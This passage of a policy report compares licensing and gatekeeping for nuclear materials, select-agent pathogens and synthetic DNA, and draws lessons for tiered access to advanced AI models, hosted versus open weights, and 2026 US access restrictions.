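# Licensing access to powerful technologies: evidence from nuclear, biological and financial regulation, and what it implies for advanced AI

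## What a licence to use a dangerous technology does

A licence is advance permission from an authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license drivers, pharmacists, banks, nuclear reactor operators and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. Licensing lets an authority examine applicants before they can cause harm, whereas criminal law mostly deals with harm afterwards. This matters most where the harm would be too large for any fine or prison sentence to remedy.

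The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines licences broadly, to include certificates, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines permits more narrowly. Under its definition, a permit exists only where a statute empowers an agency to decide, the agency has discretion, a court can review the decision, and the agency affirmatively allows something that the statute would otherwise forbid.

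Permits in this sense fall between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. Under a general permit, which is close to exemption, the agency describes a class of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the description may go ahead unless the agency objects. Under a specific permit, which is closer to prohibition, nobody may start until the agency has studied their case and agreed. Biber and Ruhl think the choice should depend on how much harm the activity could do and what the procedure costs both the agency and the applicant. Studying every case is expensive, so it is worthwhile only where a careful decision can prevent serious harm or secure a large benefit. Dangerous technologies therefore tend to require something close to a specific permit, though their mildest forms often need little more than a general one.

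### Making, holding and using

A state can require permission to make, hold or use something. For example, a factory needs permission to produce morphine, a pharmacy to stock it and a doctor to prescribe it. The pharmacy's licence to stock morphine does not allow the pharmacist to manufacture it.

The law can require a licence to make, hold or use a dangerous technology, and the choice affects what the authority can see. Few organisations make a dangerous product, so officials can watch those that do closely, but a licence to make it does not control who buys it. A licence to hold suits objects that stay in one place and that an inspector can count. A licence to use applies closest to the harm, but it brings in the most applicants, and officials seldom know what those people do from day to day.

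Making an AI model means training it, holding it means having a copy, and using it means sending it requests. Toh and Jain (2026), who propose graded access to AI in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that existing rules and company safety policies mostly set duties for developers and leave largely open who else may have the capability once a developer has built it.

### Regulators and private gatekeepers

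The gatekeeper, who decides on access, can be a private firm instead of an official. A bank decides whether to open an account, and a supplier of synthetic DNA decides whether to fill an order. The bank must by law carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which involve establishing who the customer is and watching for suspicious use. Other firms may vet customers voluntarily, under their own policies.

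*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave an early account of the idea, asking when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that others mainly committed and benefited from, but that they could have prevented. The standard example is an accountant who refuses to sign a company's accounts, but the company can look for another accountant. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) contrasts auditors with large firms at the centre of an economy, which can devastate a business partner by dropping it. US agencies have used that power. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, ordered American Express to monitor the independent debt collectors it worked with. As with the accountant, a firm's refusal to serve a customer is effective only if rival suppliers would refuse too.

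Private gatekeeping is less accountable than licensing by a regulator. An applicant can ask a court to review a regulator's refusal, and Biber and Ruhl make that part of their definition of a permit. When a company enforces the rules, Van Loo finds less transparency, less public involvement and little chance that a judge will overturn the arrangement. He also thought the practice was too new and too little studied to judge whether it does more good than harm.

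### From application to withdrawal

Gatekeepers in very different fields follow much the same sequence. Onboarding is the part from application to first use. For example, a quarry company that wants to buy explosives for the first time would go through onboarding.

The company's application states what material it wants, how much, where it will store it and who will handle it. The authority then checks that the company exists and that the person who signed the form is who he claims to be. A background check follows, usually against criminal records. It can catch a person with a known history, but a clean record shows only that the applicant has not been caught. Next, the company must show that it needs the material. An official can check whether there is a quarry at the address and whether the quantity fits the rock that the company plans to move. The company must also prove competence, for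 example with a certificate for the person who will fire the charges, which helps prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse.

If the authority grants a licence, it attaches conditions, which might include a limit on quantity, a locked store and a logbook. Many licensing systems also have access tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous uses. Toh and Jain propose three tiers for AI. Anyone could use the least capable systems, even anonymously. More capable systems, meant for research and development, would require registration, proof of identity and usage terms that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and every use would be recorded. Each system would be assessed on four measures, which are its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. It would go into the highest tier indicated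 by any one of them, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would assign the tiers, because no one independently verifies the classifications when developers classify their own systems.

Once the quarry has its explosives, inspectors can compare the logbook with what is in the store. The licence expires after some years, and renewal gives the authority a reason to look again. Biber and Ruhl point out that renewal is usually much easier than a first application, since the holder has already gathered the information and learned the procedure. The authority can also withdraw the licence, but the explosives remain in the store and somebody has to collect them.

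### Four ways to fail

Wrongful admission means giving access to someone the gatekeeper should have refused, such as when a clerk rents a car to someone with a forged driving licence. Wrongful refusal is the opposite mistake, such as when a recent immigrant cannot open a bank account because she has no utility bill in her name. It also covers people with a legitimate use who give up partway through applying, and a gatekeeper who counts only formal rejections will miss them.

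Bypass means getting the capability without applying to the gatekeeper, like someone who drives for years without ever taking a driving test. An insider has valid access and misuses it, like a nurse with a key to the hospital drug cabinet who takes opioids to sell.

A stricter entry check reduces some of these problems but can worsen others. It lowers wrongful admissions but usually raises wrongful refusals, and when dangerous applicants are rare, it can turn away many honest people for each dangerous one it stops. Suppose that 100,000 people apply and ten of them intend harm. A check that stops nine of the ten, and wrongly stops one in a hundred honest applicants, will turn away about 1,000 honest people. Whether that is justified depends on what the nine would have done. As Biber and Ruhl explain, much of the cost of getting a permit is the same for small and large applicants, so it burdens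 small firms most and favours established ones. Stricter checks also don't stop people from bypassing the licensing system, and may give them more reason to do so. They do little about insiders, who have already passed.

### Hosted access and model weights

The quarry's explosives sit in one store. An AI model can be much easier to take back than those explosives, or impossible, depending on what the user received. A trained model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on when developers should release weights, says they "capture what the model has learned". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. A person with hosted access never gets a copy. She sends a request over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back the answer.

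The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of access to AI models. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model. The next levels give access through a chat application, then through an interface to which other software can send requests, then through one that lets customers retrain the model for their own needs while it stays on the provider's machines. Beyond that, users can download the weights, which is the step that matters for licensing. At the most open level, they also get the training data and code, all without restrictions.

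While a model stays closed, according to Toh and Jain, its provider can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, improve safeguards, cut off a customer or retire the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says only that closed developers can "in theory" block malicious users. That caution is fair, because a provider has to notice misuse before it can act on it. The provider also cannot recall answers that a customer has already saved.

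Withdrawing access can take only hours. On 12 June 2026 the US company Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and that the company disabled both models for all customers that day, including Americans, to be sure of complying. A provider can cut off one group of customers without the others only if it can tell them apart, which depends on what it asked them at onboarding. Withdrawal can also be reversed. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

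Nobody could have done the same with downloaded weights. Websites that distribute models can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual users. Determined users can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere, and an inspector cannot count copies as he would boxes of explosives. Anyone who has a copy can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Customers have also removed safeguards through a provider's retraining interface, but there the provider can detect the attempt and end access.

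Model weights that a developer withholds can still be stolen. The same international report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Theft may also be unnecessary, since the report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A person whom a provider refuses today may be able to download a comparable model before long.

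Before 2026, licences for access to AI models existed mostly as proposals. That year Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could exploit, and governments and companies began to restrict access to models. President Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. By the end of the month OpenAI was offering its newest model only to customers the administration had approved, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic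 limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Officials and companies had to decide within weeks who should get access and what proof to require, questions that regulators of other dangerous technologies had dealt with for decades.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Sandia National Laboratories' *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, a review of risk assessment in US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, examined nuclear, chemical, aviation and offshore drilling oversight for methods that might transfer. It relied on published literature, interviews with officials and regulated laboratories, and a panel of experts. This is a sensible way to find ideas, but expert opinion cannot establish how often a check fails.

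Written rules are the easiest evidence to obtain. A reader can learn from them what the drafters intended, which checks are required and whom the rules don't cover, but not whether a busy clerk carries out the checks. Economic theory helps to predict how applicants and gatekeepers will respond to a rule, given assumptions about what they want and know, but it seldom gives the size of the effect.

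Covert tests give more direct evidence of how licensing works in practice. An investigator applies on behalf of an invented applicant and sees whether the licence is granted. One success proves that the system had a weak point at the time, but failures are weaker evidence that it is secure, because such tests are usually few. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, then all of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three failures out of three are therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a system that would admit up to 63 per cent of such applicants. Thirty failures out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10 per cent. The results may also differ from what real criminals would achieve, because investigators choose where to probe, and criminals may be more patient or less skilled than they are.

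Programme records count applications, refusals, inspections and withdrawals, which is good evidence that a system is active. However, a low number of refusals could mean either that the system deters bad applicants or that it approves them with little scrutiny. The records also omit people who bypassed the licensing system and people who never applied because the form was too long.

By comparing places or periods with different rules, statistical studies can detect effects that records alone cannot show. They work best on frequent events, such as delays, costs and the founding of firms. Dean and Brown (2000), cited by Biber and Ruhl, found that firms were larger on average in industrial areas with heavier regulatory burdens. This is consistent with the view that permits keep small firms out, though the correlation could have other causes. Statistical studies are less useful for rare disasters,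 which provide very little data. If an accident happens on average once in twenty years and a new licence has no effect on it, there is still a 61 per cent chance that none will happen in the first ten years under the licence.

Case reports provide detail that statistics lack. After a failure, investigators can reconstruct who applied, which check failed and what happened next. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. But case reports don't show how often checks fail, because investigators study only the failures that come to light and miss applicants who got through without ever being suspected.

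## The written rules for nuclear materials and plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a federal monopoly in the US. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors and work with nuclear material if they had a licence. The commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

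The Act covers three kinds of material, which the NRC (2026) describes in a proposal to revise its licensing rules. Source material is natural uranium and thorium. Special nuclear material is processed or enriched material, such as reactor fuel. Byproduct material is what nuclear processes create or make radioactive, including the contents of many medical and industrial devices. Section 30.3 of the federal regulations (eCFR) prohibits anyone from making, acquiring, owning, transferring or using byproduct material without a licence or an exemption.

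A specific licence names its holder, who must apply for it. A general licence is a standing permission in the regulations, open to anyone who meets its terms, though some users must register. These correspond closely to Biber and Ruhl's specific and general permits. Small enough quantities, such as the speck of material in a household smoke detector, need no licence.

### A company applies for a source

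Suppose a new company wants to survey the rock around oil and gas wells, work called well logging. It would lower an instrument containing a radioactive source down the borehole, and detectors would record how the rock affects the radiation. The source is a sealed metal capsule, usually no larger than a fingernail.

The company needs a specific licence. In 2023 the application fee was $4,800, followed by an annual fee, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) On the form, the company states which radioactive material it wants, how much, for what purpose and where it will keep it. It also names the person responsible for radiation safety and describes the staff's training, the equipment and the procedures. The reviewer sends questions until the two sides agree on the terms.

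Most of these questions test whether an honest company would handle the material safely. Reviewers must also establish who the applicant is and whether it has a legitimate need, as the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* sets out. They screen every new applicant, and if they don't know the company, an official visits its premises before it gets a licence. A reviewer who suspects fraud must notify two offices at NRC headquarters, and the case may go on to the FBI.

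The NRC doesn't publish the detailed guidance for these checks because it treats the guidance as security-related information (Dorman, 2022, *Proposed Rule*). Secrecy makes it harder for a fraudulent applicant to prepare, but also prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the checks are.

The licence fixes the type, form and maximum quantity of material, as well as the authorised locations and purposes. The holder must apply for an amendment to change any of these terms, and cannot transfer the licence to a new owner without the NRC's consent. Holders of larger quantities must also guarantee money for cleaning up when they close. For some unsealed materials the guarantee is $225,000, or $1,125,000 above a higher limit. The guarantee matters because an owner may abandon a source that is still dangerous. One that a clinic left behind in Goiânia, Brazil, killed four people in 1987.

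Once the company has the licence, it can order its source. The seller must first verify that the licence covers the type, form and quantity ordered, so the seller also controls access. Under the eCFR, the seller of a well-logging source can do this by reading a current copy of the licence. The seller may also ask the regulator, but FindLaw's *Transfer of byproduct material*, a copy of the same rule, presents this as a fallback for when other methods are unavailable or the seller wants to confirm information it has received.

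Sellers of the most dangerous sources need more than a copy of the buyer's licence. They must check with the authority that issued it or use the NRC's License Verification System, an online service connected to the regulators' records. The check also covers the buyer's existing stock, so a seller should not send a third source to a hospital that is licensed for two and already owns two.

The stock figures come from the National Source Tracking System, a federal database in which companies report each dangerous source they make, transfer, receive or dispose of. The well-logging source is not dangerous enough to be included. Instead, the company must count its own sources every six months, and inspectors check whether it follows the regulations and its licence.

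### How the duties change with the category

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ranks radioactive sources by how badly they could injure someone who handled them or stayed close to them without shielding, from Category 1 (the most dangerous) to Category 5. The well-logging source is in Category 3. The table shows how the main duties change by category, with injury descriptions taken from the NRC response to the GAO.

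| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent injury | Likely after a few minutes | Possible after minutes to hours | Possible after several hours |
| Seller's check of the licence | Verification system or issuing authority | Verification system or issuing authority | A copy of the licence is enough |
| National Source Tracking System | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federal background check for unescorted access | Yes | Yes | No |
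| Watching for loss or theft | Detect any attempted removal immediately | Verify weekly that the material is there | Periodic count, every six months in well logging |

The rules change most between Categories 2 and 3, and the NRC and the GAO disagree about whether they should. The NRC defends the change on the basis of injury, since a Category 3 source is unlikely to kill anyone. The GAO also counts economic damage. Its report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) warned that a Category 3 quantity, scattered by conventional explosives, could cause billions of dollars in socioeconomic costs. If economic damage counts, it is hard to justify letting sellers of Category 3 sources rely on a copy of the buyer's licence.

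The NRC came close to changing this. In December 2021 its commissioners approved work on a rule for Category 3, and a year later Dorman sent them a draft. It would have required sellers to use the verification system or contact the issuing authority no more than seven days before a transfer. Applicants would have had to show that they would use the material as stated, for example by installing safety equipment before getting the licence. The draft would also have stopped new sales of Category 3 devices to holders of general licences, whom the regulator has not examined individually. The staff estimated a net cost of about $23.1 million but recommended the rule for benefits they had not expressed in money.

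By then GAO investigators had exploited the weakness by buying Category 3 material with forged licences. In March 2024, however, the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", according to the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, and the NRC abandoned the rule the next month. The GAO had recorded no further action by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on making paper licences harder to forge, and expected to finish it in early 2027. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2025 would require central tracking and stronger verification for Category 3, but the GAO found that it had not advanced by February 2026. In June the GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations the GAO had called priorities a year earlier.

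### Agreement States

A company that wanted to survey wells in Pennsylvania would apply to the state instead of the NRC. Pennsylvania is one of 40 Agreement States, which have taken over the licensing of most nuclear materials within their borders under their own laws. These states regulate about 20,000 licensees, nearly nine in ten of the total, while the NRC has about 2,700 specific licences of its own. The NRC still regulates reactors in every state, nearly all federal agencies, and materials in the remaining states.

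The NRC signs an agreement with a state only if it finds the state's programme adequate to protect the public and compatible with the NRC's own. The NRC reviews the programme periodically and can take back its authority. A company with a state licence can work temporarily where the NRC is the regulator, but it must notify the NRC first.

Under this arrangement, a seller may receive licences issued by 41 different authorities, which is a good reason for a central verification system. The arrangement also slows changes to the rules. The abandoned Category 3 rule would have given Agreement States three years to adopt matching requirements, whereas the NRC's own licensees would have had 30 days.

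### Checks on people

A licence lets an organisation hold the material, but an employee with a key can still steal it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered certain licensees to fingerprint anyone with unescorted access to dangerous sources. The NRC's *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013) put security duties for Categories 1 and 2 into permanent regulations, 10 CFR Part 37.

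Under Part 37, the company decides who can have unescorted access. It first appoints a reviewing official, investigates that person, and declares under oath that they are trustworthy and reliable. The reviewing official then investigates everyone else who needs unescorted access. The FBI checks their fingerprints against criminal records, while the company verifies their identity, education and work history and asks about their character. These enquiries go back seven years. The reviewing official can withdraw access at any time. Under the rules in force in late 2026, the company must repeat the investigation every ten years.

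Companies clear their own staff, and NRC inspectors check that they have followed the procedure. Much therefore depends on how carefully a company's reviewing official weighs an old conviction or an unexplained gap in someone's career. Employers know their staff better than the NRC does, but their need to fill positions may make them more lenient.

10 CFR 73.56 sets stricter rules for unescorted access to nuclear power plants, because an insider could sabotage a reactor. The plant's operator checks applicants' criminal records and work history, and also their credit history, since debts can make a person easier to bribe. Applicants take a psychological test. Once they have access, they must report their own arrests, and supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and every three for certain critical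 jobs. Another part of the regulations requires random drug and alcohol tests.

Continued observation matters because people change. A worker who was trustworthy at 25 may be in serious debt or in touch with extremists at 40. A colleague at a plant might notice such a change within weeks, perhaps years before the next records check.

The NRC also licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls. They must pass its examinations and meet medical standards, in addition to passing checks by the company that runs the plant.

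### Exports and international inspections

Exporting byproduct material, reactors or reactor fuel requires permission under Part 110 of the NRC's regulations. Exports of reactors and fuel also generally require a cooperation agreement between the United States and the receiving country. That country's government must promise to use them only for peaceful purposes, protect them from theft, and obtain American consent before passing them on. The Department of Energy separately controls exports of nuclear know-how, including its release to foreign nationals inside the United States.

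US inspectors can no longer count the material covered by these end-use conditions whenever they like, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, provides an international check. Countries that joined it without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, of all their nuclear material. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors check these declarations against what they find and measure, and they leave seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Safeguards cover only material that could contribute to a nuclear weapon, so they would not apply to the well-logging company's source.

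Inspectors can check declared nuclear activities more easily than they can find undeclared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that accept it. Even with the protocol, safeguards can detect diversion but cannot physically prevent it. Export licensing could not stop suppliers who evaded it either. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, for example, sold enrichment technology through a covert network.

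### Changes since the 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations by 23 November 2026. The agency is running late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a table compiled from the NRC's schedule, put the final rule on plant security in January 2027 and those on Part 37 and byproduct material at the end of March. The existing duties therefore remained in force in late 2026, although the NRC had proposed to relax several of them.

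The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) sets out the proposed changes to Part 37. Companies would no longer have to send the NRC their certificates for reviewing officials. Security training and meetings with the local police, now annual, could take place every three years unless something important changed. Companies could also stop verifying each week that Category 2 material was still there. According to the NRC, that check was meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed, but workers handle many such sources every day and would notice a theft anyway. This argument is convincing for a device that goes out on jobs each morning, but less so for one that spends months in a storeroom. There, the company would depend on its alarms, and the proposal would also drop the separate requirement to maintain and test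 them.

The NRC would also abolish the ten-year reinvestigation, because no company had revoked anyone's access as a result of one since the requirement took effect in 2013. This could mean the procedure is useless, perhaps because employers deal with troublesome staff long before ten years are up. It could also mean a records check is poor at finding people who have become dangerous. If so, it might be better for companies to replace the check with the closer observation that power plants use than to drop it entirely.

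For lower-risk equipment, the NRC proposes a "standard general license". Instead of applying for a specific licence, a construction company with a portable gauge for measuring soil density, for example, could register, pay a fee and certify that it understood the rules. The NRC points out that most specific licences for such gauges are almost identical, so negotiating each one achieves little. This is a good argument for standardising safety conditions, but reviewers also use applications to check whether a company is genuine. Under the new system, an inspector might be the first official to look closely at the company. The proposal limits the possible damage by barring these users from accumulating enough material to fall under Part 37, and it does not list well logging as an eligible activity.

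In October 2026 the NRC also published a direct final rule to raise the quantities of material that need no licence. Such a rule takes effect without a further decision unless it draws significant objections. The new limits come from a table the NRC wrote to decide which containers need warning labels, as the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) explains. Companies in Agreement States cannot use the larger limits until their state adopts them.

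For power plants, the changes mainly concern speed. The executive order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a reactor licence (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). It followed years of industry complaints about the cost and length of reviews. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional new route to a reactor licence. Part 53 gives a central role to calculations of how likely different accidents are, while the older routes rely more on prescriptive requirements (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A rule published on 3 November sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. The most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule and simpler ones 12 months or less (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) also proposes changes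 to plant security and to the fitness-for-duty rules, which include drug and alcohol tests.

Another rule, from October, lets applicants reuse safety data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and that its safety standards had not changed. Its ability to review applications thoroughly within the new deadlines depends partly on its staff, who have been leaving faster than usual. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced people had left and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

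## The written rules for dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA

An inspector learns much less from counting vials of bacteria than from counting radioactive sources, because a microbiologist could take a trace from a vial, grow more of it elsewhere and leave the vial looking untouched. Most pathogens also exist in nature, and companies now make stretches of their DNA to order. The United States controls the organisms through the Federal Select Agent Program, in which officials approve each laboratory and each person. Buyers of synthetic DNA mostly need no such approval, and the companies that sell it decide whom to supply.

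### How the select agent rules grew

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of research microbes. He claimed to be buying for a laboratory, and the supplier sent him three vials. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them. A laboratory that only kept agents it already had did not need to register, so the government had no full list of who held which agents.

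Congress extended the rules from transfers to possession and people after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people and which the FBI later attributed to an army scientist with authorised access. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, made it a crime for certain categories of people to possess select agents. In 2002 Congress required laboratories that held select agents to register, even if they never transferred them, and introduced an FBI records check for everyone with access.

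Two agencies have run the Federal Select Agent Program since 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to human health, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles threats to animals and plants.

Later changes dealt more with the risk from insiders. President George W. Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009. The agencies followed its recommendation to repeat the FBI check every three years instead of every five, according to APHIS and CDC's *Security Risk Assessments*. In October 2012 they also created Tier 1, a group of the most dangerous select agents, with extra security requirements that took effect in April 2013. Tier 1 includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax.

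### A researcher joins a registered laboratory

Suppose a microbiologist takes a job at a university laboratory that studies plague. The university must already have a registration that lists the agents it holds, the rooms where it keeps them and the people allowed access to them. It must also have a Responsible Official, an employee with the authority to make the laboratory follow the rules. The Responsible Official must also pass the FBI check, as must the owners and senior managers of a private organisation if they have a managerial role in its select agent work.

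The Responsible Official applies to add the microbiologist to the registration, and the CDC issues her an identifying number. She then fills in the FBI's *FD-961 Form*. A new applicant attaches a photograph and two sets of fingerprints taken by the local police, and the Responsible Official signs to confirm the form is complete. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and national security databases and reports to the CDC, which decides whether to approve her. This procedure is called a security risk assessment.

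The university therefore confirms that she needs access, the FBI checks for grounds to refuse it, and the CDC grants or denies it. By contrast, holders of the most dangerous radioactive sources approve their own staff for access.

The law defines a "restricted person", who may not have access, as someone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
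- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has ever been committed to a mental institution, or has been found by a court or similar authority to be dangerous or incompetent because of mental illness
- is a citizen of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, and is not a permanent US resident
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces.

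The FBI also looks for terrorist crimes, links to violent organisations and work for a foreign power.

Most of these grounds are facts that a clerk can establish from records, which makes decisions quick and consistent but also crude. A conviction counts even if the judge imposed only probation, unless a court has since set it aside or the person has been pardoned. Marijuana counts as an illegal drug even in states that allow it. An Iranian scientist on a work visa cannot have access, however well her colleagues know her. If a foreign researcher sends the form before entering the country, the FBI finds no record of legal entry and classifies him as a restricted person, which would wrongly deny him access.

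The check covers only what is in the records when it is run, though the agencies can cancel an approval at any time if they learn something new.

Approval is given to a person for a particular job. If the microbiologist moves to another registered laboratory, she needs a new assessment before she can work with select agents there. For a visit, her employer can instead send the host a letter confirming her approval, and the host asks the agency to add her to its registration. The rules define access as the ability to gain possession, so anyone with a key to the freezer needs approval, even if they will never open a vial.

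### Tier 1 checks and daily work

Because plague is in Tier 1, the university must also judge whether the microbiologist is suitable before she starts. The regulations require this assessment but leave much of its content to the laboratory, so two laboratories could follow the rule and reach different decisions about the same person. The university would typically check her qualifications, call her former employers and interview her. It continues to assess her after she starts, and staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own problems. Nuclear power plants have a similar system, but their rules specify far more.

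She also needs training in safety, security and emergencies, with a refresher every year. People with access to Tier 1 agents get an annual briefing on insider threats. The laboratory must have several physical barriers around the agents, an alarm system and an arrangement for guards or police to respond quickly.

Before the microbiologist can send a sample to a colleague at another laboratory, that laboratory must be registered for the agent and the programme must approve the transfer. The recipient then reports that the package has arrived. These checks close the gap that Harris used, because the supplier no longer has to decide for itself whether a customer's laboratory exists.

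Inspectors can visit without warning. They compare the laboratory's records with the contents of its freezers, and its practices with its written plans. For serious violations, the programme can agree a plan of corrections, suspend or revoke the registration, refer the case for a fine or notify the FBI. A laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release. However, bacteria multiply, so an inventory that matches the records does not prove that nobody has taken any.

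The university's registration and the microbiologist's approval each last up to three years. If the university permanently ends her access, it must immediately tell the agency and give the reason. The agencies' guidance does not require it to report a temporary suspension. This spares people a federal record over a minor dispute, but a laboratory could also be worried enough about someone to lock them out without the regulator knowing.

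The programme covers only the select agents on its list, which leaves out many harmful microbes, such as those that cause tuberculosis and HIV infection. This is partly why an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, could keep a large collection of pathogens without federal officials knowing. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory.

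### How a supplier screens a DNA order

DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, usually written as the letters A, C, G and T. A biologist who needs a particular gene can send its sequence of letters to a company, which builds the molecule and posts it to her. Laboratories do this routinely to develop drugs, vaccines and crops. The select agent rules cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a buyer would need to be registered to hold it. They do not cover most shorter pieces, which are harmless on their own.

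A careful supplier checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, it checked every stretch of 200 nucleotides. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch was a "sequence of concern" if its closest match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. Related organisms share many genes, so without this exception a supplier would keep stopping orders for ordinary bacterial genes that dangerous bacteria also have.

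A vaccine developer may have a legitimate need for a sequence that produces a match, so the supplier's staff look at what the sequence does, who wants it and why. They might confirm that the customer works at the institution she named, ask about her project and check that the institution has the approvals it needs. Then they fill the order, refuse it or report it. Checking the customer can also reveal problems that the software cannot detect, such as a false address.

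Comparing sequences with known threats works less well when the danger is new. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI can help to redesign a sequence so that it keeps a harmful function but screening software does not recognize it. Under newer rules, screening therefore covers what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, which is harder to automate. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that suppliers were due to begin applying such a standard on 13 October 2026, but that eleven days earlier the government had not published its promised guidance on how to do so.

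### Why the supplier is the gatekeeper

A supplier of synthetic DNA is well placed to stop a dangerous order because it sees the sequence and knows the customer before it makes the DNA. A government office that approved every order would need to read confidential designs from thousands of laboratories, nearly all of which are harmless designs, and would delay the orders.

*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for voluntary guidelines backed by government encouragement rather than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. The US took the voluntary route in 2010, when the federal health department (HHS) published recommended checks in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow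 a common screening protocol based on government guidance.

Flexibility turned out to be a weaker argument than it looked. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government did not finish revising its guidance until 2023, although the consortium had updated its own standards in 2017. Competition is a bigger problem. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a paying customer, and Gammack points out that a supplier that skips screening may win the business. Kraakman's accountant has the same weakness. Test purchases have shown that some suppliers ship orders they should have stopped.

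Large suppliers have therefore asked the government to regulate them. They might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, but a supplier that already screens voluntarily also has an honest reason to want its competitors to screen.

### The law in the United States

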